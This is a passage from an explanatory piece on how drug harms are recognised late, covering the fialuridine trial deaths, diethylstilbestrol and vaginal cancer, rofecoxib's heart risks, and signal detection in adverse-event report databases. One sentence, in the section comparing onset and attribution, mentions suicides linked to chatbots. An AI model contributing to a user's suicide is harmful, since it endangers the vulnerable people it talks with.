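Dying liver cells release enzymes such as ALT into the blood, so doctors usually treat a sharp rise as a sign of damage. In hepatitis B, such a rise, called a flare, can also be a sign of recovery, because the immune system clears the virus by killing infected cells. In the 28-day trial the virus became undetectable in nine patients, and eight of them had flares as it disappeared. The six-month protocol therefore had no rule for reducing the dose when ALT rose. The doctors, the company and the FDA had discussed this at length and did not want to stop treatment in the patients it was helping most.

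The flare explanation was probably right for most of those patients. In the seven who became severely ill in 1993, ALT rose on average to less than twice its level before treatment, while bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, rose more than tenfold from normal. A strict enzyme rule might have stopped the trial, but it would have been triggered by patients who were mostly getting better, and it could have missed patient 4.

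#### The healthy volunteers and the half-life

In March 1993, Lilly began giving fialuridine to 16 healthy volunteers in Indianapolis to compare a syrup with tablets. After two doses of 5 milligrams, one man's level of the liver enzyme ALT had quadrupled. Lilly stopped his treatment on 25 March, the day after the first patient in the NIH trial took a dose. His enzyme levels kept rising for a week after his last dose and took five weeks to return to normal. A second volunteer had a similar rise, but his levels fell even though he took three more doses.

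Neither man had hepatitis B, so neither could have been having a flare of the disease. The Institute of Medicine nevertheless thought Lilly had been right to continue the study. The volunteers had no symptoms, and 10 milligrams was far less than the totals of 100 to more than 1,000 milligrams that sick patients had apparently tolerated. The argument about dose is fair, but it assumes the earlier patients had tolerated the drug as well as people then believed.

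The revised half-life came from blood samples from the same volunteers. An older test had given a half-life of one to four hours. A test about 100 times more sensitive, which Lilly did not have working until mid-June, gave 28 to 30 hours. When a drug is taken every eight hours, the amount in the body levels off at about 1.3 times a single dose if the half-life is four hours, and at nearly six times if it is 29 hours. Fialuridine probably built up less than that, because the long half-life applies only to the last, slowest part of its removal from the body. The Institute of Medicine thought the right figure would have made the NIH doctors warier but would not have stopped a trial that seemed to be succeeding.

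### The dispute over whether anyone could have known

An FDA task force reported in November 1993 on what the earlier trials could have revealed. It counted any illness within six months of the last dose that might reflect liver or pancreas damage, and any rise in liver enzymes to more than three times the starting level, whatever the likely cause. About 30 percent of the 79 patients in the three earlier trials had raised enzymes, and ten had a clinical event. The researchers had attributed none of those ten events to the drug, because they considered each case separately and found a more recent explanation each time. The task force wanted companies to start by assuming that the drug had caused every harm, and then try to refute that.

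The Institute of Medicine objected that almost any drug for a serious disease would look dangerous under this rule. Its own estimates of background death rates support this. Among 43 HIV patients, a rate of 10 to 20 percent a year means two to four deaths in six months even if the drug is harmless. A worst-case count of deaths caused by the drug would include all of them, and longer follow-up would add more. The Institute preferred that doctors judge each case on all the evidence, including autopsies, and that the company look for patterns in the combined results.

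This answers the proposal to attribute every death to the drug, but it is a less convincing defense of explaining deaths one at a time. A doctor can be right that each death has a plausible alternative cause and still be wrong to conclude that the drug caused none of them. The task force and the Institute disagreed less on this point than their language suggests, since both wanted companies to report cumulative results.

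The Institute of Medicine tested whether comparing observed deaths with the expected number would have revealed the harm. It applied this method to every trial from 1989 to 1993, assuming that 2 to 4 percent of patients with hepatitis B alone would die each year. Only the six-month trial produced convincing evidence of harm, and doctors had stopped that trial before anyone in it died. The 28-day trial shows why the method fails. At the assumed rates, 24 patients followed for about seven months would have between 0.3 and 0.6 deaths, so one death, that of patient 4D, would occur by chance between a quarter and two-fifths of the time. The strange combination of symptoms that killed him was much better evidence than the number of deaths, but the method doesn't take symptoms into account.

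Public Citizen (1993), a consumer group that Ralph Nader founded, made the harsher accusation that Lilly had covered up liver damage in the healthy volunteer. It said Lilly could have prevented the deaths by getting the NIH to stop the trial in late March or early April. Three of the five patients who died seem to have started the drug after that. According to Public Citizen, the volunteer spent four weeks in hospital because of his liver, and Lilly did not tell the FDA until 27 July, although the rules required companies to report serious and unexpected reactions within ten days. The Institute of Medicine says instead that all the volunteers were already living at Lilly's research unit, and that staff encouraged this man to stay on while they investigated. Lilly's duty to report within ten days depends partly on whether that stay counts as hospitalisation.

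Public Citizen also pointed to enzyme rises in some monkeys, including one with about 30 times the normal level, which both the FDA task force and the Institute had discounted. Its claim that there was "no question" Lilly should have stopped the NIH trial is too strong, because a temporary rise in a man without symptoms does not normally stop trials elsewhere, and enzyme levels poorly predicted the poisoning that followed. Enzymes had also risen in several earlier patients without hepatitis B, but they had HIV, and other infections or medicines could have caused the rises. The volunteer was healthy, so his rise was harder to explain by anything except the drug. Prompt notice would have given the NIH doctors a chance to consider his case alongside patient 4D's before most of their patients had started.

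The official reviews mostly cleared the researchers. The NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident", according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). The FDA, though, formally warned the researchers and companies about breaches of reporting and protocol rules. In 1995 the Institute of Medicine found no evidence of negligence by the researchers or companies. A lawyer for the families of two patients who died and for a third patient who had fallen ill called the Institute's report "a whitewash" that relied on what the researchers and companies chose to disclose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Deaths in Drug Test Called Unavoidable*.

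Given what the NIH doctors knew in June 1993, they could hardly have acted much faster once patient 2 fell ill. But "unavoidable" also implies that nobody could have arranged the trial so that fewer people were at risk by then, which is harder to accept.

### Slower enrolment, longer follow-up and new rules

The NIH panel recommended that long trials admit only 20 to 25 percent of patients each month. The Institute of Medicine agreed, but estimated that a 25 percent limit would have shortened treatment by only one month for half of the poisoned patients, who would still have taken a substantial amount of the drug. Limiting monthly enrolment does little when the harm takes three months to recognise.

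A longer pause after the first few patients would have prevented much more harm. Suppose two of the ten early patients had started in March and the other eight had waited four months. Seven of the ten became severely ill, so there is a 14 in 15 chance that at least one of the first two would have been among them. Most likely, at most two people would have been poisoned instead of seven. Four months is a short wait in a disease that usually progresses over years. But in early 1993 nobody had a particular reason to choose four months, and a four-week pause would have seemed cautious but prevented almost no harm.

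The reviewers disagreed about how long to watch patients after treatment. The FDA task force wanted six to nine months after every early trial, while the NIH panel wanted this only when there was some scientific reason to suspect delayed harm. The Institute of Medicine advised researchers to state and justify a follow-up period in each protocol, with at least six months for drugs suspected of altering DNA. Longer follow-up would have revealed the third death among the retreated HIV patients sooner. It would not have helped with patient 4D, because he died within the six months of follow-up that his trial already had, and his doctors learned of his death almost at once but attributed it to something else.

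The Institute of Medicine also wanted an independent person or group to analyse results as they came in, instead of waiting for completed forms from every patient. It admitted that the fialuridine trials already had good monitoring of this kind. It also supported comparison groups, but warned that a trial of 20 to 40 people will miss most harmful effects even with one.

In 1994 the FDA proposed rules requiring more complete and more frequent reports of harm in trials, apparently in direct response to fialuridine, according to BioWorld. The proposal drew largely on the task force's recommendations and included reports every six months on deaths and other serious events. The Institute of Medicine thought such frequent reports would slow work on drugs for cancer and other deadly diseases, in which serious events are common whatever the treatment. In 2010 the FDA chose a middle course, requiring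 companies to report a serious, unexpected reaction promptly if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. For illnesses that these patients often suffer anyway, companies must pool the cases and report them if they are more frequent with the drug than in a comparison group, which may come from past patients. Trials as small as those of fialuridine would rarely have enough cases for that comparison to reveal a difference.

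## Diethylstilbestrol and rofecoxib, and the difference between late harm and late attribution

Fialuridine's harm took about three months to appear, and doctors stopped the trial within 12 hours of recognising it. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and rofecoxib each reached millions of people before anyone stopped them. Doctors gave DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women, and about two decades passed before the women's daughters fell ill. Doctors then found the cause within a few years, so most of the lost time was onset latency. Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, probably began to cause heart attacks within months of a patient's first tablet. Merck kept selling it for more than four years after the first strong evidence of harm, so most of the time lost with rofecoxib was attribution delay.

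### A cancer in the daughters

DES dates from 1938 and was the first non-steroidal oestrogen that worked as a tablet. In *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) Pregnancy Treatment* (2015), the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst recounts that many doctors in the 1940s blamed repeated miscarriage on a shortage of hormones, and that studies in Boston seemed to show DES could correct the shortage. Between 2 and 4 million American women took the drug while pregnant, and their babies looked normal at birth.

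In the late 1960s, doctors in the Boston area treated eight young women, aged 15 to 22, for clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer that is rare even in older women. "None of us had heard of it in young people," Herbst recalled in UChicago Medicine's *The DES saga*. According to the epidemiologist Dick Clapp, one patient told her doctor that her mother had taken DES, and the doctors then asked the other patients.

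Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer tested the idea with a case-control study, published in April 1971 as *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*. Such a study compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. For each of the eight patients, they chose four girls born in the same hospital within five days of her. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES during the pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 other mothers.

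In seven of the eight sets of five families, exactly one mother had taken DES, and she was the patient's mother. If the drug had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance of this would be one in five for each set and (1/5)^7, or 1 in 78,125, for all seven. A stricter calculation leaves out the patient whose remark suggested the idea, since her case can't also confirm it. The chance is then 1 in 15,625, still far lower than the 1 in 28 for TGN1412.

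Eight patients were enough because almost no young woman gets this cancer without a special cause. Later studies put the risk at about 1 in 1,000 exposed daughters, so researchers who instead followed 1,000 of them into adulthood could have expected only one case. The case-control method avoids this problem by collecting the rare cases first, but it cannot measure the risk itself because the researchers decide how many healthy people to include.

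Doctors prescribed DES to women who had bled or miscarried, and the patients' mothers had more of these problems than the other mothers did, so the problems themselves, rather than DES, may have caused the cancer. But women had miscarried long before the 1940s, and the daughters they had later did not develop this cancer as teenagers. *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987) adds that the number of cases followed American sales of DES for pregnancy, which is hard to explain if the drug was harmless.

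The FDA told doctors in November 1971 to stop using DES in pregnancy, about seven months after the paper appeared. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, estimated that 10,000 to 16,000 girls a year had been exposed before birth during the 1960s. If prescribing continued at that rate, another 6,000 to 9,000 girls were exposed during the seven months, of whom six to nine would develop the cancer. A faster decision would have helped them, but not the daughters already born. Patients were diagnosed between ages 7 and 35, most between 14 and 22. DES had been most popular from 1948 to 1955, so many of the daughters exposed in those years were still teenagers when the FDA acted.

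A registry that Herbst and a colleague set up in 1971 has since recorded more than 700 cases, about two-thirds of them (roughly 470) in women with known exposure to DES. If 2 to 4 million women took the drug and half their children were girls, a risk of 1 in 1,000 implies 1,000 to 2,000 cases among the daughters. Either the registry has missed many cases or one of the estimates is too high.

### What the 1953 trial could have revealed

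By 1953, eighteen years before the halt, there was good evidence that DES did not work. *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value* (Dieckmann, 1953) reported a double-blind trial at the University of Chicago in which DES did not reduce miscarriages or premature births among the 840 women who took it. *Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (Brackbill and Berendes, 1978) reanalysed the published figures and found significantly more miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns among the women who took DES.

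Most doctors ignored the trial. At the meeting where Dieckmann presented it, Smith, one of the Boston researchers and an authority in the field, replied that DES had "saved many babies", according to *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949*. Supporters could also argue that Dieckmann had studied healthy women, while the Boston doctors had treated women who had bled or lost several pregnancies. This objection was fair, but Dieckmann had also reanalysed his patients in groups chosen to match the Boston ones. The Boston evidence had a worse flaw because its hormone tests did not measure progesterone, the hormone DES was supposed to restore.

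Following the children from Dieckmann's trial would probably not have exposed the cancer. The 840 women would have had about 420 daughters, and at a risk of 1 in 1,000 there is a two-in-three chance that none of them developed it. Examinations in adolescence might have revealed adenosis, benign glands in the vagina that many exposed daughters without cancer had and that researchers later linked to the cancer. The cancer took about 19 years to appear, but a trial can test within nine months whether a drug prevents miscarriage. If doctors had stopped prescribing DES in 1953 because it was useless, they would have prevented many of the cancers without knowing that the drug caused them.

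### VIGOR and two explanations for the same heart attacks

Rofecoxib did work. Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 produces substances that cause pain and swelling, while COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so Merck designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. COX-1 also makes thromboxane, which helps blood clots form, and COX-2 makes most of the body's prostacyclin, which limits clotting.

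Merck's VIGOR trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis, who joined between January and July 1999. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported the results in November 2000. Over a median of nine months, patients on rofecoxib had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and other serious stomach problems as those on naproxen, with 2.1 per 100 patient-years against 4.5. The relative risk, which is the ratio of the two rates, was 0.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval (loosely, the range of values that fit the data) of 0.3 to 0.6.

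Heart attacks, however, were more common on rofecoxib (0.4 percent) than on naproxen (0.1 percent). Bombardier and colleagues presented this as a reduction with naproxen, giving a relative risk of 0.2 (0.1–0.7), and did not discuss whether rofecoxib might have raised the risk. Both explanations had a plausible mechanism. Naproxen blocks COX-1, which makes platelets less likely to clump, much as aspirin does. Rofecoxib lowers prostacyclin without lowering thromboxane, which should favour clots. A placebo group would have distinguished between the two explanations, but VIGOR had none, as *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* points out. Its patients needed a painkiller for months, so giving some of them a placebo would have been difficult.

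The published figures also left out three heart attacks, all in patients on rofecoxib. Editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published the trial, recalculated the result in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005). Including the three cases raised rofecoxib's relative risk from 4.25 (1.39–17.37), based on 17 heart attacks against four on naproxen, to 5.00 (1.68–20.13), based on 20 against four. At least two of the trial's authors had known of the three cases four and a half months before publication. According to CMAJ, the Canadian medical journal, Merck replied that they had occurred after a cut-off date set in advance. The omission was serious, but the published figures gave readers nearly as much reason for alarm as the corrected ones. Presenting the result as a benefit of naproxen probably did more to delay attribution.

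Naproxen alone could explain a fivefold difference only if it prevented four in five heart attacks. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, combined 11 observational studies and found that people taking naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk (0.75–0.99). Allowing for that much protection reduces VIGOR's relative risk from 5.0 to 4.3. Even with the lowest value in VIGOR's interval and the greatest protection in naproxen's, the relative risk is about 1.3, so some harm from rofecoxib remains. But most of those 11 studies did not exist in 2000, and three that appeared in 2002 supported the naproxen explanation. Merck-funded studies tended to find more protection than the others.

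The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000 and put them before a committee of outside advisers in February 2001. Merck was marketing rofecoxib aggressively at the time (Berman, 2021, *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*). The drug's label carried a warning about heart attacks and strokes from April 2002, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*.

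### APPROVe and the claim of 18 safe months

The trial that ended sales had a different purpose. In APPROVe, Merck wanted to know whether rofecoxib prevented polyps in the bowel, and since polyps cause no pain, half the patients could take a placebo. Between February 2000 and November 2001, 2,586 people joined, and 1,287 of them took 25 milligrams of rofecoxib a day, half the dose in VIGOR. The investigators stopped treatment on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of the trial's safety board and steering committee, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide the same day. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, reported the numbers of heart attacks, strokes and other events involving clots:

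| Period | Rofecoxib: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) |
| Months 19–36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) |
| Whole trial | 46 (1.50) | 26 (0.78) | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) |

Bresalier and colleagues wrote that the increased risk "became apparent after 18 months". According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* (2006), Merck, which thousands of patients were suing, argued in court that shorter use had been safe. If that was right, rofecoxib took a long time to cause harm, and VIGOR, with a median follow-up of nine months, could not have detected it.

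The table supports this less than it seems to. The confidence interval for the first 18 months runs up to 2.15, so the data for that period are compatible with a doubled risk as well as with no added risk. The relative risk then rose from 1.18 to 4.45 mostly because the rate in the placebo group fell by two-thirds, while the rate on rofecoxib rose by less than a third. Nobody has a good explanation for why the placebo group's rate would fall so much after 18 months. If it had stayed at 1.13, the later relative risk would have been about 1.5.

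A harm that begins on the first day can also look late because cases take time to accumulate. If rofecoxib raised the event rate from 0.78 to 1.50 per 100 patient-years from the start, a trial of APPROVe's size would have about eight extra events a year. After six months there would be four extra events, which is about the difference between groups that chance alone typically produces. After 18 months there would be 12, roughly twice what chance typically produces, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. A constant increase of this size would therefore tend to become detectable at about 18 months. The actual excess at that point was only two, which doesn't fit a constant doubling especially well, but the shortfall is within the range of chance.

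Bresalier and colleagues had supported their claim by testing whether the relative risk stayed constant through the trial. They reported a P value of 0.01, meaning that a constant risk would produce a pattern at least this uneven in about 1 of 100 trials. In June 2006 the journal issued a correction because the analysts had used time itself, while the analysis plan had specified the logarithm of time. On a logarithmic scale, the step from month 1 to month 2 is as large as the step from month 18 to month 36, so the early months count for much more. With the planned method the P value was 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. The journal also deleted the summary's statement that event rates were similar in the first 18 months, according to HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study*.

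The correction removed the evidence that the risk began late, but did not prove that it began early. Stephen Lagakos, the journal's statistical consultant, concluded that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe. Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that Merck stood by the 18-month figure. Lagakos also raised a problem with how the trial counted events. It included only those that occurred during treatment or within 14 days after it, and 32 percent of patients on rofecoxib stopped early, compared with 25 percent on placebo. Twenty-five people stopped rofecoxib because of high blood pressure, compared with seven on placebo. If such people were more likely to have a heart attack a month after stopping, the trial would have missed some of the drug's early harm.

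Some of that harm was visible anyway. Blood pressure in the rofecoxib group had risen within four weeks. Heart failure and fluid in the lungs became more common after about five months, with a relative risk of 4.61 (1.50–18.83), though no independent committee had checked those diagnoses.

Later evidence mostly suggests that the harm began early. In VICTOR, a trial in patients who had had surgery for bowel cancer, half of those on rofecoxib had taken it for 7.4 months or less when Merck withdrew the drug. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues (2007), in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*, found a relative risk of 2.66 (1.03–6.86) for cardiovascular events. That estimate rests on only 23 events, and it fell to 2.41 (0.93–6.26) after adjustment for differences between the groups, such as more diabetes among those on rofecoxib. Merck urged caution about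 trials that had ended early, according to Patient Care Online's *Vioxx Trouble Started Early and Stayed Late* (2007).

The final analysis of the APPROVe trial, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), followed most patients for at least a year after treatment. It counted 59 heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. The relative risk was 1.79 (1.17–2.73) and did not change much over time. The data fitted an early rise in risk that lasted for a year after patients stopped taking the drug. The excess in the year after treatment was not statistically significant, so continued harm after stopping is possible but not established.

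### How early the evidence was strong enough

If the risk began within months, Merck and the FDA could in principle have recognised it soon after launch. To find out when the risk became detectable, Jüni and colleagues added up the heart attacks in 18 trials in the order the data became available. Before VIGOR there were only 16 heart attacks and no sign of a difference. VIGOR added 24. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the relative risk was 2.30 (1.22–4.33). It was no lower in trials shorter than six months, at 2.33 (0.90–6.03), than in longer ones, at 2.17 (1.03–4.59). Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

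In Jüni and colleagues' breakdown, the relative risk was 2.93 (1.36–6.33) against naproxen but only 1.04 (0.34–3.12) against placebo. They correctly noted that this contrast could easily be due to chance. But with so few heart attacks, their test could also have missed a real difference, for the same reason that APPROVe could have missed an early risk. So the trials alone could not rule out the naproxen explanation in 2000.

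Comparisons with placebo avoid that argument. In 2009 Joseph Ross and colleagues published an analysis of 30 such trials with 20,152 participants, all of them Merck's own. They counted deaths from any cause together with events involving clots:

| Data available by | Relative risk against placebo (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93–5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.05 |
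| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | below 0.001 |

The estimate changed little after June 2001, but it became more certain. Ross and colleagues emphasised the June 2001 result, which came nearly three and a half years before the withdrawal. That date slightly favours their argument, because anyone who retests the data each time a trial ends will get a p-value below 0.05 by chance more than one time in 20. April 2002, the month of the label warning, is easier to defend. Merck went on selling the drug for another 29 months after that.

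MDedge, a medical news site, reported that Merck called the analysis's methods flawed and that all its authors were or had been consultants for people suing the company. Those ties are a good reason to check their choices, but Jüni and colleagues, with Swiss public funding and no declared conflicts of interest, had already reached a similar conclusion in a different way.

Medical records show the same slow gain in certainty. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data* (2026) compared British patients taking rofecoxib with past users. In data from the drug's first two years on sale, the relative risk of a major cardiovascular event was 1.48 (0.95–2.32). With three years of data, it was 1.46 (1.18–1.81). The estimate barely changed, but only the three-year figure was statistically significant.

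### Onset and attribution side by side

The two delays can occur in any combination:

| | Quick attribution | Slow attribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Short onset** | TGN1412: illness within about an hour, and a halt the next day | Rofecoxib: heart attacks probably within months, then over four years of dispute |
| **Long onset** | DES and vaginal cancer: about 19 years to appear, a few more to explain | DES and breast cancer: perhaps 15 years or more to appear, then decades of study |

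DES is in the table twice because different harms from the same drug can take different lengths of time to attribute. Breast cancer is common, so a few cases among women who took DES prove little, whereas seven exposed patients had been enough to establish the link to vaginal cancer. *Diethylstilbestrol and the risk of cancer* (1979) reported a relative risk of breast cancer of 2.89 for the mothers, but also reported that most studies were too small to detect a 50 percent increase. *Randomised trial of high doses of stilboestrol and ethisterone in pregnancy* (1980) followed up women who had taken part in a trial decades before. Four of those given hormones had developed breast cancer and none of the others had. With groups of similar size, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. Studies by the US National Cancer Institute did not link DES to breast cancer in daughters aged 40 and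 over until 2011, four decades after the halt. Herbst still wrote in 2015 that the mothers "appeared to have" a higher risk.

Fialuridine falls somewhere in the middle for speed of attribution, since its doctors took about eight months to understand one case and 12 hours to understand another. Suicides linked to chatbots are relatively slow to attribute because people also kill themselves for many other reasons.

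Longer follow-up means that someone is watching when a cancer appears, but it cannot make the cancer appear sooner. For a harm like the one DES caused, researchers have to follow the patients' children until adulthood. Early changes in the body can shorten the wait if doctors know which ones to look for, such as adenosis in the daughters of women who took DES or raised blood pressure in people taking rofecoxib. Blood pressure is especially useful because it can be measured in every patient, while only a few have heart attacks.

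Settling the dispute over VIGOR required a placebo group, and more follow-up would have done little to help. APPROVe had a placebo group from February 2000, but it was a fairly small trial of people at moderate risk. A placebo-controlled trial several times larger, started in 2001, could probably have settled the dispute in about a year.

When a drug causes a common harm, doctors can define it and check reported cases more carefully. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled, the relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 3.88 (1.88–8.02) where an outside committee reviewed the heart attacks and 0.79 (0.29–2.13) where there was no committee or the reports were unclear. VIGOR, one of the trials with a committee, compared rofecoxib with naproxen, so the choice of comparison drug may explain part of the gap. Still, counting chest pain from other causes as heart attacks adds cases to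 both groups and makes a real difference harder to see.

Jüni and colleagues could do their analysis only because the FDA had made its files public, which showed a fivefold risk in VIGOR where the published paper implied a fourfold one. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from the lawsuits to show that Merck's internal analyses in April 2001 had found higher mortality among patients taking rofecoxib in two trials. The published papers included no test of this difference. Ross and colleagues argued that independent researchers should be able to use trial data to check for harm, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner*. The FDA and Merck already had most of these data in 2001, so more openness would have helped mainly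 by letting people with less at stake pool them.

### What early action would cost

A regulator that acted on every early warning would also remove useful drugs. Suppose it checked each drug for ten unrelated harms and withdrew the drug if any of them was significantly more common than in the comparison group. A harmless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of failing each check, so the regulator would withdraw about 22 percent of harmless drugs. Repeating the checks as new data arrived would raise that percentage.

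Rofecoxib was also harder to judge in 2000 than it looks now. The 4,047 VIGOR patients who took it had 16 more heart attacks than the patients on naproxen, but 65 fewer serious stomach problems, including 21 fewer perforations, obstructions or severe bleeds. Death rates were similar, at 0.5 percent on rofecoxib and 0.4 percent on naproxen. Bombardier and colleagues cited an estimate that drugs like naproxen killed 16,500 Americans a year through stomach and bowel damage. A patient with a history of bleeding ulcers and a healthy heart might reasonably have chosen rofecoxib even knowing everything in the FDA's files.

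Regulators already act on thin evidence much of the time. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) covers 95 drugs that companies or regulators withdrew because of deaths. Most of the decisions rested on reports of individual cases, and in some of them the drug's role was never clear. Sweden withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999. A low standard of evidence doesn't guarantee speed, either. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38 stayed on sale for more than two years after the first reported death.

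The objection is strongest against withdrawal, but a regulator can take milder steps. In VIGOR, only 4 percent of patients had a history of heart disease or stroke that called for aspirin. They had eight heart attacks on rofecoxib and none on naproxen, which accounted for half of the excess heart attacks in the trial. These are small numbers from a subgroup, but a rule against giving the drug to such patients would have sacrificed very little of its benefit. The rule would have mattered more outside the trial. Among people on Medicaid in Tennessee, more than 40 percent of rofecoxib users had a history of cardiovascular disease. Jüni and colleagues estimated that the drug would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 70 such users, against one for every 556 people like those in the trials. A strict warning in early 2001, together with a large placebo-controlled trial, would have kept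 rofecoxib available to people with stomach problems and healthy hearts while researchers found out how dangerous it was.

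## How adverse-event reports reveal a drug's harm, and how long that takes

The strongest evidence against rofecoxib came from large trials that Merck was running for other reasons. Most drugs never go through such large trials after they go on sale, so regulators rely heavily on *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect that a drug has harmed someone. A single report is weak evidence, but regulators have often had nothing better. Among the 462 withdrawn medicines that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, case reports were the best evidence for 85 percent of those launched in the 1950s and 35 percent (nine of 26) of those launched between 2000 and 2008.

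### From a suspicion to a regulator's decision

If a man with diabetes loses sight in one eye a few months after starting a new medicine, his doctor may well blame the diabetes, and nobody files a report. If the doctor suspects the drug, she can report it to the regulator or the company. An American company that learns of a serious reaction missing from the drug's label has 15 days to tell the FDA. Staff translate the doctor's description into a standard vocabulary, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same event, and they remove duplicates. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year on everything it regulates, including food and medical devices. National regulators also send reports on medicines to VigiBase, the World Health Organization's global database.

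Analysts use software to pick out drugs and events that are reported together unusually often, because there are too many reports to read them all carefully. They then read the reports behind each pair to see how soon the illness followed the drug, whether it eased when the patient stopped, whether it returned when the patient took the drug again, and what else could have caused it. If they still suspect the drug, they have a *signal*, meaning information strong enough to justify investigating whether the product causes a harm. Assessors also look at trials and health records, and the regulator may then change the label, restrict the drug's use or withdraw it.

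Most suspected links between a drug and an adverse event never reach the safety committee of the European Medicines Agency (EMA). In the six years after new European rules took effect in 2012, regulators reviewed more than 26,000 of these potential signals, and the committee assessed 453, according to EMA's *Six-year review shows success of the EU signal management system*. More than half of the committee's recommendations led to changes in a medicine's product information.

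### Comparing reports with other reports

A database of reports contains only people who fell ill. It has no record of how many others took the drug and stayed well, so analysts can't calculate a risk from it. They ask instead whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs, which they call *disproportionality*. Suppose a database holds a million reports:

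| | Reports naming the event | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 12 | 1,988 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 997,000 | 998,000 |

The event appears in 0.6 percent of the drug's reports and 0.1 percent of the other reports. Dividing the first share by the second gives a *proportional reporting ratio* of about 6. If the event were only as common in the drug's reports as in the others, two of the drug's reports would include it.

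*Factors Affecting the Timing of Signal Detection of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hashiguchi, Imai and colleagues, 2015) gives a common rule for what counts as a statistical signal: at least three reports, a ratio above 2, and a chi-square statistic above 4. Chi-square measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce, and chance alone gives a value above 4 about one time in 20. Here chi-square is about 49, so the pair passes easily.

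Now suppose the event is a heart attack, 5 percent of reports for other drugs name one, and the drug raises the risk by 30 percent. If reports rise in proportion to cases, 130 of the drug's 2,000 reports will name a heart attack, instead of the expected 100. Chi-square is about 9, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the ratio is only 1.3, and more reports will not raise it to 2.

A harm that fails the test can cause many more cases than one that passes. Among a million people with a 1 percent yearly risk of a heart attack, a 30 percent rise means 3,000 extra heart attacks a year. In the same group, a sixfold rise in a disease that strikes one person in 100,000 each year means 50 extra cases. Reports are therefore a poor way to find a harm like rofecoxib's. Lowering the threshold to 1.2 would not solve this, because people who take one drug differ from people who take another. A diabetes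 drug will usually have more reports of heart attacks than an antibiotic, because diabetes damages the arteries.

Small numbers cause a different problem. If analysts expect a sixth of a report for some pair, a single report produces a ratio of 6. The *information component*, which the WHO's monitoring centre uses, pulls such ratios towards no effect. A common version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected number, divides one by the other, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

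| Observed reports | Expected reports | Plain ratio | Ratio after adding half a report to each | Information component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 6 | 2.25 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 120 | 20 | 6 | 5.9 | 2.6 |

A value of 0 means no excess, and each additional point doubles the ratio. Analysts flag a pair only if the value minus two standard deviations is still above 0. Twelve reports pass this test easily, but a single report fails. Because the rule sets no minimum ratio, the heart attacks would also narrowly pass, as would many pairs whose small excess has nothing to do with the drug.

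### What distorts the reports

A reporting ratio compares shares of reports, so a ratio of 6 does not mean that the drug multiplies anyone's risk by 6. If the drug in the first table also upset users' stomachs, and 2,000 of them reported it, the original event's share of the drug's reports would halve and the ratio would drop to 3, even though the event would be as common among users as before.

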